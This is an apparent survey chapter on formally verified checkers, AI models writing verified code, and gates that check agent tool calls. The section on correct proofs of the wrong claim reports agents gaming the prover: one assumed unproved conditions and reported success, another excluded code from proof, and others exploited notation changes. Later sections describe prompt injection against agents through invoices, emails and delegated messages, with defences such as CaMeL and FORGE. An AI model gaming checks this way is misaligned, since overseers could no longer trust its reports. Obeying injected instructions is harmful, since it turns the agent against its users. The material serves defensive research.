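Keel is a replacement for BCF's checker that accepts the same proof format. Cai and colleagues first wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean, a programming language whose checker can verify proofs about programs. They then proved that if the function accepts a proof, the formula that the proof is meant to refute can never be true.

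The argument is an induction over the steps of the proof. Cai and colleagues proved for each of the 50 rules that if everything derived so far is true whenever the formula φ is true, then the rule's conclusion is too. An accepted proof ends by deriving "false", which is never true, so φ can never be true either. One of the rules looks up algebraic identities in a table, and each of the 164 entries needed its own proof. A failed proof for one of these entries exposed an unsound rule in BCF.

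The kernel can't run Lean, so they also wrote the checker in a restricted form of C that they had defined inside Lean. In this definition, a program gets stuck if it reads outside an array or does anything else that C leaves undefined, much as Necula and Lee's imaginary Alpha gets stuck on a forbidden access. They proved that the C version never gets stuck, frees all the memory it allocates, and accepts only proofs that the mathematical version accepts.

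A correct checker could still bring down the kernel if a small malicious file kept it busy for hours. Keel therefore starts with a time budget and a memory budget, both proportional to the size of the input, and deducts from them before any operation whose time or memory use depends on the input. If either budget runs out, Keel rejects the proof, so the budgets can make it reject a safe program but not admit an unsafe one.

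Cai and colleagues compared the checkers on 1,588 program files, mostly from networking and monitoring projects such as Cilium and Calico, and on 1,891 separate proof files. The kernel with Keel and the kernel with BCF's checker loaded the same 1,226 programs and rejected the same 362. The researchers also made 64 million test proofs by altering existing ones, and Keel didn't crash, hang or leak memory on any of them.

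| | BCF's checker | Keel |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of C | about 5,000 | about 6,600 |
| Separate proof files accepted, of 1,891 | 1,522 | 1,538 |
| Typical time for small proofs (98.6% of the total) | 12–13 µs | 12–13 µs |
| Median time for the rest | 110 µs | 55 µs |
| Median peak memory | 10 KB | 13 KB |
| Forged proofs | accepts | rejects |

Overall, Keel checked proofs in the kernel 1.3 times faster. The speedup comes from storing each expression only once, which lets Keel tell whether two expressions are equal by comparing two numbers, and not from the proof of correctness. But the result shows that a verified checker need not be slow.

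Most of the work was in writing the checker and its proofs. The proof that the C code matches the mathematical version is 52,398 lines long, and the proof about time and memory adds 12,863. Cai and colleagues designed the system and decided what to prove, and they used Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to help write the checker and its proofs. Lean checked every proof. Later additions take less work. Adding 13 algebraic identities took 633 lines of Lean and no change to any C function.

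### What the proof leaves out

Keel still depends on the C compiler, a 268-line program that prints the C code, and the definitions of machine arithmetic, restricted C and the kernel functions it calls. Most of all, it depends on the eBPF verifier, which determines when a proof is needed and builds the formula. If the verifier wrongly classifies an access as safe, it never requests a proof.

The verifier has had serious flaws. Vivian Voss lists some from 2017, 2020 and 2021 that let someone with limited access to a machine take control of its kernel or escape from a container, as well as flaws from 2026 in the verifier and in the interpreter that can run eBPF programs. Such attacks require permission to load a program, and since version 5.13 Linux has had a build option that withholds this permission from ordinary users by default.

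Researchers have also searched for such flaws systematically. In *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues describe Agni, a tool that translates the verifier's range-tracking code into logical formulas and tests whether the ranges always contain the true value. Agni found 27 previously unknown bugs across 16 kernel versions, which later patches had fixed by accident. Six operations were still wrong on their own, but no program could exploit them because a shared step at the end corrected their results. The kernel developers accepted repairs for those six operations.

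Verification has to keep up with changes to the code. When developers made that shared step more complex, Agni's running time rose from hours to weeks, and Shachnai and colleagues had to split the problem into smaller parts. Agni now runs as part of the automatic tests for changes to the verifier, but it covers only the range tracking in a verifier of about 20,000 lines.

Lyu and colleagues tested more of the verifier by writing down the safety rules, generating programs and looking for cases where the verifier's verdict disagreed with the rules. They found at least 13 new bugs. Some made the verifier reject safe programs, while others could leak kernel data or give an attacker full control. They had to write the rules themselves because no complete statement existed. They described eBPF safety as "more like folklore knowledge", scattered over mailing lists, comments and tests. Without a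 written policy, it isn't clear what a correct verifier would be. Fink calls defining a shared policy a central design problem for the Munich prototype too.

A program that passes every check must still be compiled from bytecode into machine code, and a compiler bug can make the result unsafe even if the bytecode was safe. *Applying formal methods to BPF just-in-time compilers in the Linux kernel* (Nelson, 2020) reports 16 previously unknown bugs in five of these compilers, all since fixed. The policy may also be too weak. *KRAKENGUARD* (Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues) points out that the permission to load eBPF programs is so broad that a process with it can use verified programs to spy on other users' activity.

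Systems with far more extensive proofs have failed in similar ways. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems for coordinating several computers, each with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The failures came from assumptions about the parts surrounding the verified protocols, and none of the bugs was in the protocols themselves. Eleven were in the unverified code connecting the systems to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

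### Checking the checkers

Proof assistants such as Lean can also have soundness bugs, which let someone prove a false statement. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, a widely used proof assistant now called Rocq. Its developers had confined the checking to a small core and considered the underlying theory very reliable. The bugs were in the code, which has to be fast and relies on conditions that later changes can break.

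One answer is to make the checker even smaller. Sun notes that BCF could in theory work with just two rules, bit-blasting and resolution. Bit-blasting rewrites arithmetic as statements about individual bits, and resolution concludes "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". Almost all the other rules just keep proofs short. A two-rule checker would be much easier to get right, but its proofs could become too big to be practical. Size also isn't the only thing that matters, since Keel has more code than the checker it replaces.

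Another safeguard is to have a second, independently written checker check the same proof. A forged proof then has to pass both, although this doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) provides such a checker for Lean, and it can process Lean's main library of mathematics. In the comparison between Keel and BCF's checker, a kernel that required both to agree would have rejected the forgeries.

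The most thorough way to guard against failures in a proof checker is to verify the checker, as Cai and colleagues did. Sozeau and colleagues used Coq to verify most of Coq's own core. They had to assume part of the theory because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

Trusting Keel also means trusting Lean, which checked Keel's own proof. An attacker can send Keel as many proofs as they like, each shaped to exploit a weakness, but can't choose what Lean checked. A bug in Lean would therefore matter only if Keel's own proof happened to depend on it. Someone who worried that the AI tools had found such a bug while writing that proof could run the finished proof through a second checker, only once for each version of Keel.

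## AI systems that write code together with its proof

Stricter safety policies need proofs that few people were willing to write, but AI models can now write many of them. Donaldson (2026), who largely moved from formal verification to software testing after struggling for years to make verification scale, describes the best models of late 2025 as a step change in writing formal proofs.

### From a specification to a checked program

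Suppose we want a program that finds the largest number in a list, an example that Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, use. In Lean, the task could look like this:

```
1  def listMax (xs : List Int) : Int := sorry
2  theorem listMax_correct (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) :
3    listMax xs ∈ xs ∧
4    ∀ z ∈ xs, z ≤ listMax xs := sorry
```

Line 1 declares a function that takes a list of whole numbers, xs, and returns one whole number. "Sorry" is Lean's placeholder for something missing, here the program. Line 2 starts the theorem and assumes the list isn't empty, since an empty list has no largest number. Line 3 requires the result to be in the list (∈ means "is a member of"). Line 4 requires every number z in the list to be no larger than the result, and its "sorry" marks the missing proof.

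The specification needs both requirements. Without line 3, a program could satisfy the specification by returning the sum of the numbers' absolute values, and without line 4, it could do so by always returning the first number.

The AI model has to replace both placeholders. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this task vericoding. In the paper's experiments, software inserts the model's text into the file and runs the checker. If the checker reports errors, the software sends them to the model, which tries again, up to five times on most tasks. The software also rejects common ways of cheating, such as leaving a "sorry" in the proof, and doesn't let the model edit the specification.

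The feedback makes a considerable difference. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that its models gained between 25% and 33% over 15 rounds of it.

The choice of program affects how hard the proof is. listMax can compare the first number with the largest of the rest, which makes the proof a short induction. If the largest of the rest meets lines 3 and 4 for the rest of the list, the larger of the two numbers meets them for the whole list. listMax can also go through the list while keeping the largest number so far. That program is shorter, but its proof needs an invariant about the number kept so far, which the specification doesn't mention. A model that has already chosen the second program may use up all its attempts looking for the invariant. Li and colleagues had models plan the program and proof together before writing either, which raised success rates by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points over the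 better of two other methods.

### Automatic tools and proof assistants

Dafny, Verus and SPARK find much of the proof automatically. Dafny is its own programming language, while Verus works with Rust and SPARK with Ada. The program's author adds preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. The tool then computes verification conditions, much as Necula and Lee's generator did, and passes them to an SMT solver. If the solver fails, the author adds hints, such as an intermediate claim, and tries again.

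In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the author supplies the argument and a small core program checks it. Authors can express arguments that no solver would find, but the proofs can be very long. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof, all written before the recent advances in AI. Re-verifying seL4 after adding one feature took about a person-year.

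Solvers save work but can be unpredictable. Renaming a variable can make a proof fail, and Amazon's engineers have seen verified Dafny code stop verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits.

The recipient of a Lean file can test its proof with a small checker. A Dafny file contains hints for a solver instead, so the recipient normally has to run the solver again and trust its answer.

### Scores since September 2025

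Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications, typically for programs under 100 lines. They reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. A task counted as solved if any of nine models solved it, so no single model did as well. The languages also had different mixes of tasks.

To compare the languages fairly, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, wrote equivalent specifications of 77 classical algorithms in all three.

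| | 2025 benchmark, nine models combined | 2025 benchmark, best single model | AlgoVeri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 40.3% |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 24.7% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 7.8% |

The order stayed the same, so harder tasks do not fully explain Lean's low score in 2025. But the scores went out of date within months. By August 2026, Li and colleagues had reached 48.1% on AlgoVeri in Lean, using Claude Opus 4.7 and their planning method.

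The change was even larger on CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks. Together, the nine models of 2025 solved 8.1% of them. In May 2026, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reported that agents built on newer models completed up to 96.2% of the sound tasks. It also reported arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the 161 tasks, so flawed tasks may explain some of the early failures.

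Much of the progress seems to come from letting models reason at length and use tools. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) repeated 423 of the Lean tasks with newer models, with reasoning switched off and five attempts per task. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, compared with 22.5% for GPT-5 on the same tasks in the original study.

Proving claims about existing code has also become much easier. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs that share memory. The model proved all of them, with up to 30 attempts at each. Iris has existed for over a decade, so the model may have seen some of the original proofs in training. The model also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to the Lean version of Iris.

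In October 2026, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reported that an agent using Claude Opus 5 had completed a set of 100 Lean proof tasks about software. The whole run cost $111. Four of the solutions relied on axioms that a stricter rule would forbid.

Whole repositories are harder because the proofs depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 repositories with 2,705 specifications in total. Agents had 90 minutes per repository to write all the missing functions and prove every specification. GPT-5.5 at an extra-high reasoning setting completed 27 repositories, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight.

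GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. The rest often needed long chains of intermediate results or an invariant shared by several functions. Successful agents built libraries of lemmas and used them in many proofs, while less successful ones tended to work on each specification separately. The Claude agents were often still writing proofs when time ran out, so their scores partly measure speed. Ye and colleagues published these results in August and did not test Claude Opus 5, so it isn't clear how hard these repositories are for current models.

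### Verifying an operating system kernel

Two experts, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), ran a much larger project with no 90-minute limit. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, they used many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, runs on several processor cores at once, and was not designed for verification.

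The proof is about machine code and starts from a formal description of the processor, as in Appel's foundational proof-carrying code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, the disk, the console and power failures.

The main theorem describes what can appear on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can only output "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This requires the shell to interpret the command correctly, and the kernel to load the right program and keep other programs from interfering. The theorem also covers several other commands, as well as files that survive a restart.

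The finished development has 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Agents wrote nearly 1.27 million of them, about 190 for each line of the kernel, and other tools generated the rest. Some of the agents' lines concern the processor and user programs. Agents also wrote out many steps that a person would have left to automation, because this made the proofs faster to check.

The work took 102 days and 492 agent sessions. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words. Most just asked for the next proof, but the longer ones settled design questions, which the agents handled badly. For example, the agents wrote file system specifications about the raw contents of disk blocks that became too complicated to work with. The proofs succeeded once the researchers made the agents define files and directories as separate ideas. At other times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without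 getting closer to its goal, and the researchers discarded its work and started again with clearer instructions.

The researchers spent under $3,000 on Claude subscriptions and also rented cloud machines. These costs exclude their own time, which was probably the largest expense. The $3,000 figure is also a poor guide to what the project would cost a team without their experience.

Each time the researchers changed xv6 and recompiled it, addresses moved throughout the machine code and broke many proofs. An agent typically fixed them in 35 minutes after two prompts, although the slowest repair took 12.2 hours. Easy repair is important for a gate on ordinary software, which may change every week.

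The proofs exposed 11 bugs in xv6, including some that could crash the kernel, and one in the official description of the processor. The proofs do not rule out leaks of secrets from one program to another. The theorem would also hold for a system that never prints anything, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it produces output.

### Security software in SPARK

In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote about 78,000 lines of security software, apart from one component that a person wrote. The software includes cryptographic functions, protocols for secure connections and an encrypted chat client. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the early work and Claude Opus 4.8 did the later work. The agents wrote the specifications as well as the code. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proof steps.

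SPARK's proof tool proved all 49,280 verification conditions. For some of the simpler cryptographic functions, including AES encryption, it proved that the code computes the right result. For the protocols and the newer cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers, it mostly proved only that the program has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array.

Philipp estimates that supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate is based on one cryptographic scheme, FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a similar version and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours, which gives the factor of 40. Including the time spent on review and on writing reusable instructions for the agent lowers the factor to 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative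 only, and it might look different with a more experienced developer. Model use for FrodoKEM and two other components cost €150 in total.

### Correct proofs of the wrong claim

Some of Philipp's agents tried to get around the proof tool. When one agent couldn't prove several conditions, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, an agent excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. Software can catch some of these tricks. Kan and colleagues block any edit that adds an axiom or marks a proof as unfinished, and check that no lemma has disappeared. But excluding code from a SPARK proof is sometimes legitimate, as with the part that handles network connections, so Philipp relied on a person to review the exclusions.

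A mistaken specification is harder to catch because the proof is valid and the mistake can happen without any cheating. Philipp describes two defects that remained after the tool had proved everything.

- In FrodoKEM, the code that encodes messages always packed two bits into each number. This is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The standard test cases for the smallest version passed too, and only those for the larger versions revealed the error.
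- In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, an agent put two values in the wrong order when computing encryption keys. The connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. Nothing in the specification covered the order.

Cryptographic code can also leak a secret through the time it takes to run. A proof that the code returns the right answer does not rule this out, so Philipp used separate timing tests.

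A specification can also be vacuous, meaning true for a reason that makes it useless. One xv6 theorem was supposed to show that files survive a crash, but it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it did not cover the files a crash might damage. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the problem near the end of the project and corrected it.

Weak specifications are common in benchmarks. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI had translated badly from another language. In these cases, the models met the written specification without solving the intended task.

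Specifications can omit less obvious requirements, such as speed. In five of the solutions that Ye and colleagues examined, agents had replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. The replacements met every specification because no specification limited the running time.

### Testing the specification

The usual advice is to have a person review the specification, since the checker verifies the proof. For xv6, this greatly reduces the amount to read. The agents wrote nearly 1.27 million lines, but the main theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 in the processor description. Only 1,591 of the 4,627 lines define what may appear on the console, and most of the rest describe memory and devices.

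People still miss flaws. An agent had recorded in the project's notes that the crash theorem was vacuous, but the notes were long and the researchers hadn't read that far. They found out when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished. Shorter specifications help, but the 80 doubtful ones in CLEVER were for small, separate functions, whose specifications are about the easiest to review.

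Testing can reveal what reviewers overlook. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, where the hardware allowed, and found 35 differences between the results and their model. For example, their model of the disk handled requests in order, while the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them. The theorem therefore didn't cover the emulator's disk, so they changed the model and repaired the proofs.

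A similar test works for ordinary programs if a trusted version already exists. We can run the trusted version on many inputs and check that the specification accepts its answers. Li and colleagues check their specifications against the original software in roughly this way. The inputs can be random, as in fuzzing, a testing method that Donaldson has used to find bugs in projects with millions of lines of code. If the specification rejects a correct answer, it is wrong or too strict. But a specification that accepts everything will pass this test, so we also need to try wrong answers.

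Li and colleagues do this by making small changes to a program that alter its behaviour, then checking that the specification rejects the altered versions. If line 3 were missing from the listMax specification, a version that returns the largest number plus one would pass, revealing the gap.

For some specifications, one can prove that every wrong answer fails. Suppose a and b both satisfy lines 3 and 4 for the same list. Since a is in the list and b is at least as large as everything in it, a ≤ b. The same argument with a and b swapped gives b ≤ a, so a = b. The largest number in the list satisfies the specification, so no other answer can.

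This isn't possible when several answers are acceptable. For example, the office agent's script might be allowed to write the cleaned sales records in any order. One can still prove that the specification rejects particular mistakes, such as a missing refund, but somebody has to think of those mistakes first. Trying a version of the SSH program with the two values swapped would have exposed the missing requirement. Altered programs wouldn't expose a timing leak unless the specification covered timing.

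While preparing Vero, Ye and colleagues also let agents submit proofs that no program could satisfy a specification or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs uncovered several errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs can't reveal that a specification is too weak, because weak specifications are easy to satisfy.

An agent that writes both the specification and the code, as Philipp's did, can misread a standard and then prove that its code matches the misreading. Generated tests may contain the same mistake. Philipp suggests having independent agents work from the same standard, so that their programs behave differently if one agent has misread it. He also proposes that standards bodies publish specifications that proof tools can read. With such specifications, the proofs would have failed for both the FrodoKEM error and the SSH error. No standards body will specify which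 rows matter in the sales script, so the company would have to write that part of the specification itself.

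## Checking an agent's action before it runs

One check of the sales script can cover every later run. But when the agent pays invoices, it chooses each step after reading the results of the last one, so the gate has to check each tool call as the agent makes it.

### Deciding by fixed rules

The simplest such gate is a policy engine, a program that checks each request against a set of rules and allows or refuses it. Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar are widely known examples. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), they decide mainly from facts such as who is asking, which groups that person belongs to and what the request concerns.

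These facts are often not enough to judge an agent's action. Emailing a summary to someone outside the company is harmless if the summary comes from a public brochure, but it may be a leak if the agent has just read a confidential file and a stranger's document. The request can look the same in both cases, so the gate must also check what went into the email.

### Separating the plan from the data

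CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps track of this. It builds on a suggestion Willison made in 2023 to divide the agent's work between two language models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but can't call any tools. For the invoice, the plan might be:

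```
1  invoice = read_email("latest invoice")
2  account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", invoice)
3  amount  = quarantined_model("Find the amount due", invoice)
4  pay(account, amount)
```

The interpreter, an ordinary program, runs these lines. The privileged model wrote them before anything opened the invoice, and it never receives the invoice's contents. An instruction hidden in the invoice therefore can't add a fifth line that sends somebody a file.

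It can still change the account number that the quarantined model returns in line 2. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and carries the labels over to anything computed from that value. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they describe data and don't themselves grant access. Before line 4 runs, a rule checks the labels on the account number and the amount. Each rule is a small Python function that allows or denies the call and gives a reason (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

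A rule against paying account numbers found in emails would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the genuine payment, because the supplier's real number arrives in the same email. The company could instead allow emailed numbers that are on the approved list, or the plan could look the number up in the company's own records.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of the tasks. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks, and some of the material they read contains injected instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for the design by modelling agents of this kind and proving that changes to untrusted data can't affect any value the system labels as trusted.

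The design doesn't suit every task. If a user asks the agent to work through a checklist in an email, the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes this limitation and another for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A payment rule can check the payee, but the same click might open a picture or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

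The protection can also fail when one agent delegates work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that an outsider could hijack a group of agents even though each ran CaMeL correctly. One agent passed on text it had treated as untrusted, and the next agent accepted it as part of its instructions. The fix is to send instructions and data between agents separately and keep the labels on the data. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, and an attacker who knew about the weakness could target it. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

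### Checking the whole plan first

CaMeL applies its rules when the interpreter reaches each call. If the last step of a long plan needs an approval that the plan never requests, the agent finds out only after doing everything else. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the plan before any tool runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a diagram of its possible steps and uses a model checker, which searches every path through such a diagram. One of its rules for payments is

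AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means the value depends on untrusted data. If a path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan.

CaMeLoT can also require something to happen eventually, for example that the agent closes every incident ticket it opens. A rule that checks each call separately can't express this. But CaMeLoT assumes a loop may run any number of times, including numbers that would never occur, so it rejects some safe plans.

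Meijer argued in 2026 for a similar arrangement, in which an agent submits a checkable program before it acts. Nikolaou and colleagues cite that work for the argument that agents need checks both before and during execution. The arrangement comes close to proof-carrying code, since one check covers a whole series of actions. But some values in the program, such as the account number, aren't known until it runs, so some checks have to be done then.

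### Rules about the agent's history

Many agents don't write a plan in advance. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE to control these as well. FORGE records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, and draws an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a language originally for querying databases. Two of them are, in slightly simplified form:

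```
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if". The first rule blocks an action that sends something outside the company if the action depends on both untrusted and secret material. The second marks an event as tainted if it depends on a tainted event, so the label is passed on through any number of steps. Datalog evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts, and FORGE's median decision time was under a millisecond on a customer-service benchmark.

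Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, in five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. In every row below, the software also reminds the model of the user's request after each set of tool results.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
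| A model chooses the allowed tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with strict rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with rules for each action | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The strict rules come from another system, FIDES, and block any consequential call once the agent's context contains untrusted text. Almost every useful task involves reading outside content, so the agent completed only a third of its tasks. The other FORGE rules check whether the user requested the particular action and where its target came from. They nearly doubled the number of completed tasks and let through about as few attacks as the strict rules.

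Even so, the agent completed 21 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks than with the reminder alone. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at finding another way to complete a task after a call is refused. The 0.9% overstates the danger, because the benchmark counts some attacks as successful when the agent merely attempts a forbidden call. Only 0.2% of attacks had any effect, and these worked through the agent's written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

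Blocking an action sometimes helps an agent do its job. On the customer-service benchmark, FORGE raised the average success rate on airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5% across three models, although one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse. Most of the gain came on tasks in which FORGE had blocked an action. The agent receives the reason for each refusal, so it can correct a mistake such as trying to cancel a ticket against the airline's rules.

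FORGE guarantees only that the actions passing through it obey its rules. Whoever writes the rules has to establish that no permitted action can lead to harm.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Ciliberto and colleagues want to spare people this work. In their example, it is easy to say that a self-driving car must not crash, but very hard to list every situation in which steering or braking would cause a crash. In their system, the people involved state what must remain true, and the agent has to prove that each call keeps it true.

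The agreement is a contract that includes a constraint C on the state s. The state records relevant facts, such as how much money the agent has committed and who has received which documents. Each tool comes with a model D(i, s, s′), which holds if the system might pass through state s′ when the tool runs with input i from state s. The model must allow for failures, partial results and outside changes such as the passage of time. Some of the state can be private, so the agent may see only part of it, called the view.

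When the agent requests a call, the gate, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the Airlock, works out what the agent has to prove. For a call with input i based on view v, the obligation is that every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s) satisfies

(∃s′. D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′. D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′))

The contract must hold whatever the hidden facts are and whatever happens during the call. The model must also cover the call. Otherwise, the call would pass automatically, because the model would contain no outcomes that could violate the contract.

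The agent sends a proof of this statement along with the call. If a small checker accepts the proof, the Airlock performs the call. Otherwise the agent gets an error message and can try a better proof or a different action. The calculation is the same kind that Necula and Lee's generator performed on machine code, but it covers one tool call instead of a whole program.

Like the recipient in Necula and Lee's system, the Airlock itself builds the statement to be proved. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have already exploited changes of notation in a system that accepted Lean proofs. They suggest building the statement directly in Lean's core language, where the agent's notation has no effect.

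The state can change while the agent is writing its proof. Each request therefore says how many of the Airlock's own control steps may happen before the call runs, and the proof has to cover everything those steps allow. The control steps keep the contract in force between calls. For example, suppose an agent runs cloud jobs within a budget B. If b is the bill so far, r is the highest rate at which the jobs can add to it and h is the time needed to stop them, the contract can require

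b + rh ≤ B

If the jobs cost up to €6 an hour and take half an hour to stop, this keeps €3 in reserve. The agent can't spend that money, so the Airlock can always shut the jobs down within the budget.

### A hotel, a passport and a fee

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the system with a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The Airlock holds the family's passport and the agency's €300 fee. The contract has three constraints:

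- The agent may commit at most €2,000, including charges.
- Only the consulate may receive the passport.
- Every hotel the agent books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from an AI model, with a prompt that both sides agree on when they sign.

The agency earns commission from the Hotel Belvedere, so its agent tries to book a night there for €260. The booking requires a proof that the Belvedere has a recorded rating of at least 7. The hotel has no recorded rating, so the statement is false and cannot be proved. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, but the contract keeps the first answer. It then gets a rating of 8 for the Hotel Aurora and books a night there for €900. The proof for this booking only has to show that 900 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7.

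Next, an email that appears to come from the visa office asks for the passport to be sent to a different address, and the agent tries to send it. The call would add that address to the record of recipients, which is allowed to contain only the consulate, so again no proof exists. The agent can't send the passport another way because the Airlock never gives it the file.

The agent tries to collect the agency's fee before the visa arrives. The payment tool requires a proof that all three nights are booked and the visa has been granted, so the request fails. Once the agent has sent the passport to the consulate and received the visa, the same request succeeds. The Airlock pays the agency without asking the family, so the family can't refuse to pay for finished work. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first, the family gets the €300 back.

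A policy engine could have refused all three requests by looking up a rating, a recipient and the status of a visa. Ciliberto and colleagues give an example of a fixed rule that is too strict. A limit of €600 a night keeps the bill for a three-night hotel stay under €2,000, but it rejects one night at €900 followed by two at €500, for a total of €1,900. The example isn't very strong, because a rule that kept a running total would accept those bookings.

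They argue more generally that the obligation accepts every call that anyone could safely accept, given the same models and view. If no algorithm can decide the obligation in all cases, any safe fixed rule must refuse some calls that the agent could prove safe. Proofs are therefore most useful when the right rule is too hard to compute when the call is made. The travel contract is too simple to show this advantage.

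### The theorem and its assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The argument is by induction over everything the Airlock runs. If the constraints hold when a call starts, the accepted proof establishes that they hold in every state the tool's model allows, and the model allows every state that can actually occur. The constraints therefore hold throughout the call and when the next operation starts. The Airlock's control steps need a similar proof, which it checks once at the beginning. The definitions and proofs are available in Lean.

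Three of the assumptions concern the gate. The checker must accept only valid proofs, the control steps must start the contract correctly and keep to it, and the Airlock must run as described. The parties can use attestation to confirm which software the Airlock is running. Four more assumptions connect the proofs to the outside world.

- *Coverage.* Each tool's model must include everything that can happen while the tool runs. If a booking can incur a fee that the model leaves out, the proof doesn't cover the fee.
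- *Fidelity.* The recorded state must remain a correct description of the world.
- *Adequacy.* The constraints on the record must be enough to give the protection that the parties want, and a recorded goal must mean that the work is really done.
- *Isolation.* The agent must have no way to affect the world, the record or a running tool except through the Airlock.

Ciliberto and colleagues have the Airlock record the full amount of a payment before it requests a single-use card with that limit from the payment provider. If it recorded the payment only when the receipt arrived, the agent could commit far more than €2,000 before the first receipt. Let a be the amount charged to a card, u the card's limit and r the amount in the record. Then a ≤ u ≤ r for every card, so the total charged is at most the total recorded, which is at most €2,000.

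The first inequality is true only if the provider never charges more than the card's limit, including fees, and the Airlock can't enforce that. Similarly, an authentic confirmation from a booking service proves that the service sent it, but the hotel might still cancel the room. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties list such assumptions before signing and agree who is responsible if one fails.

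They leave to future evaluation whether agents can find the proofs in time, what this costs and how many tasks the agents complete. An agent that can't find a proof can't act, and a gate that refuses every action would prevent every contract violation. Any evaluation should therefore count finished tasks as well as violations.

### Proofs that keep data private

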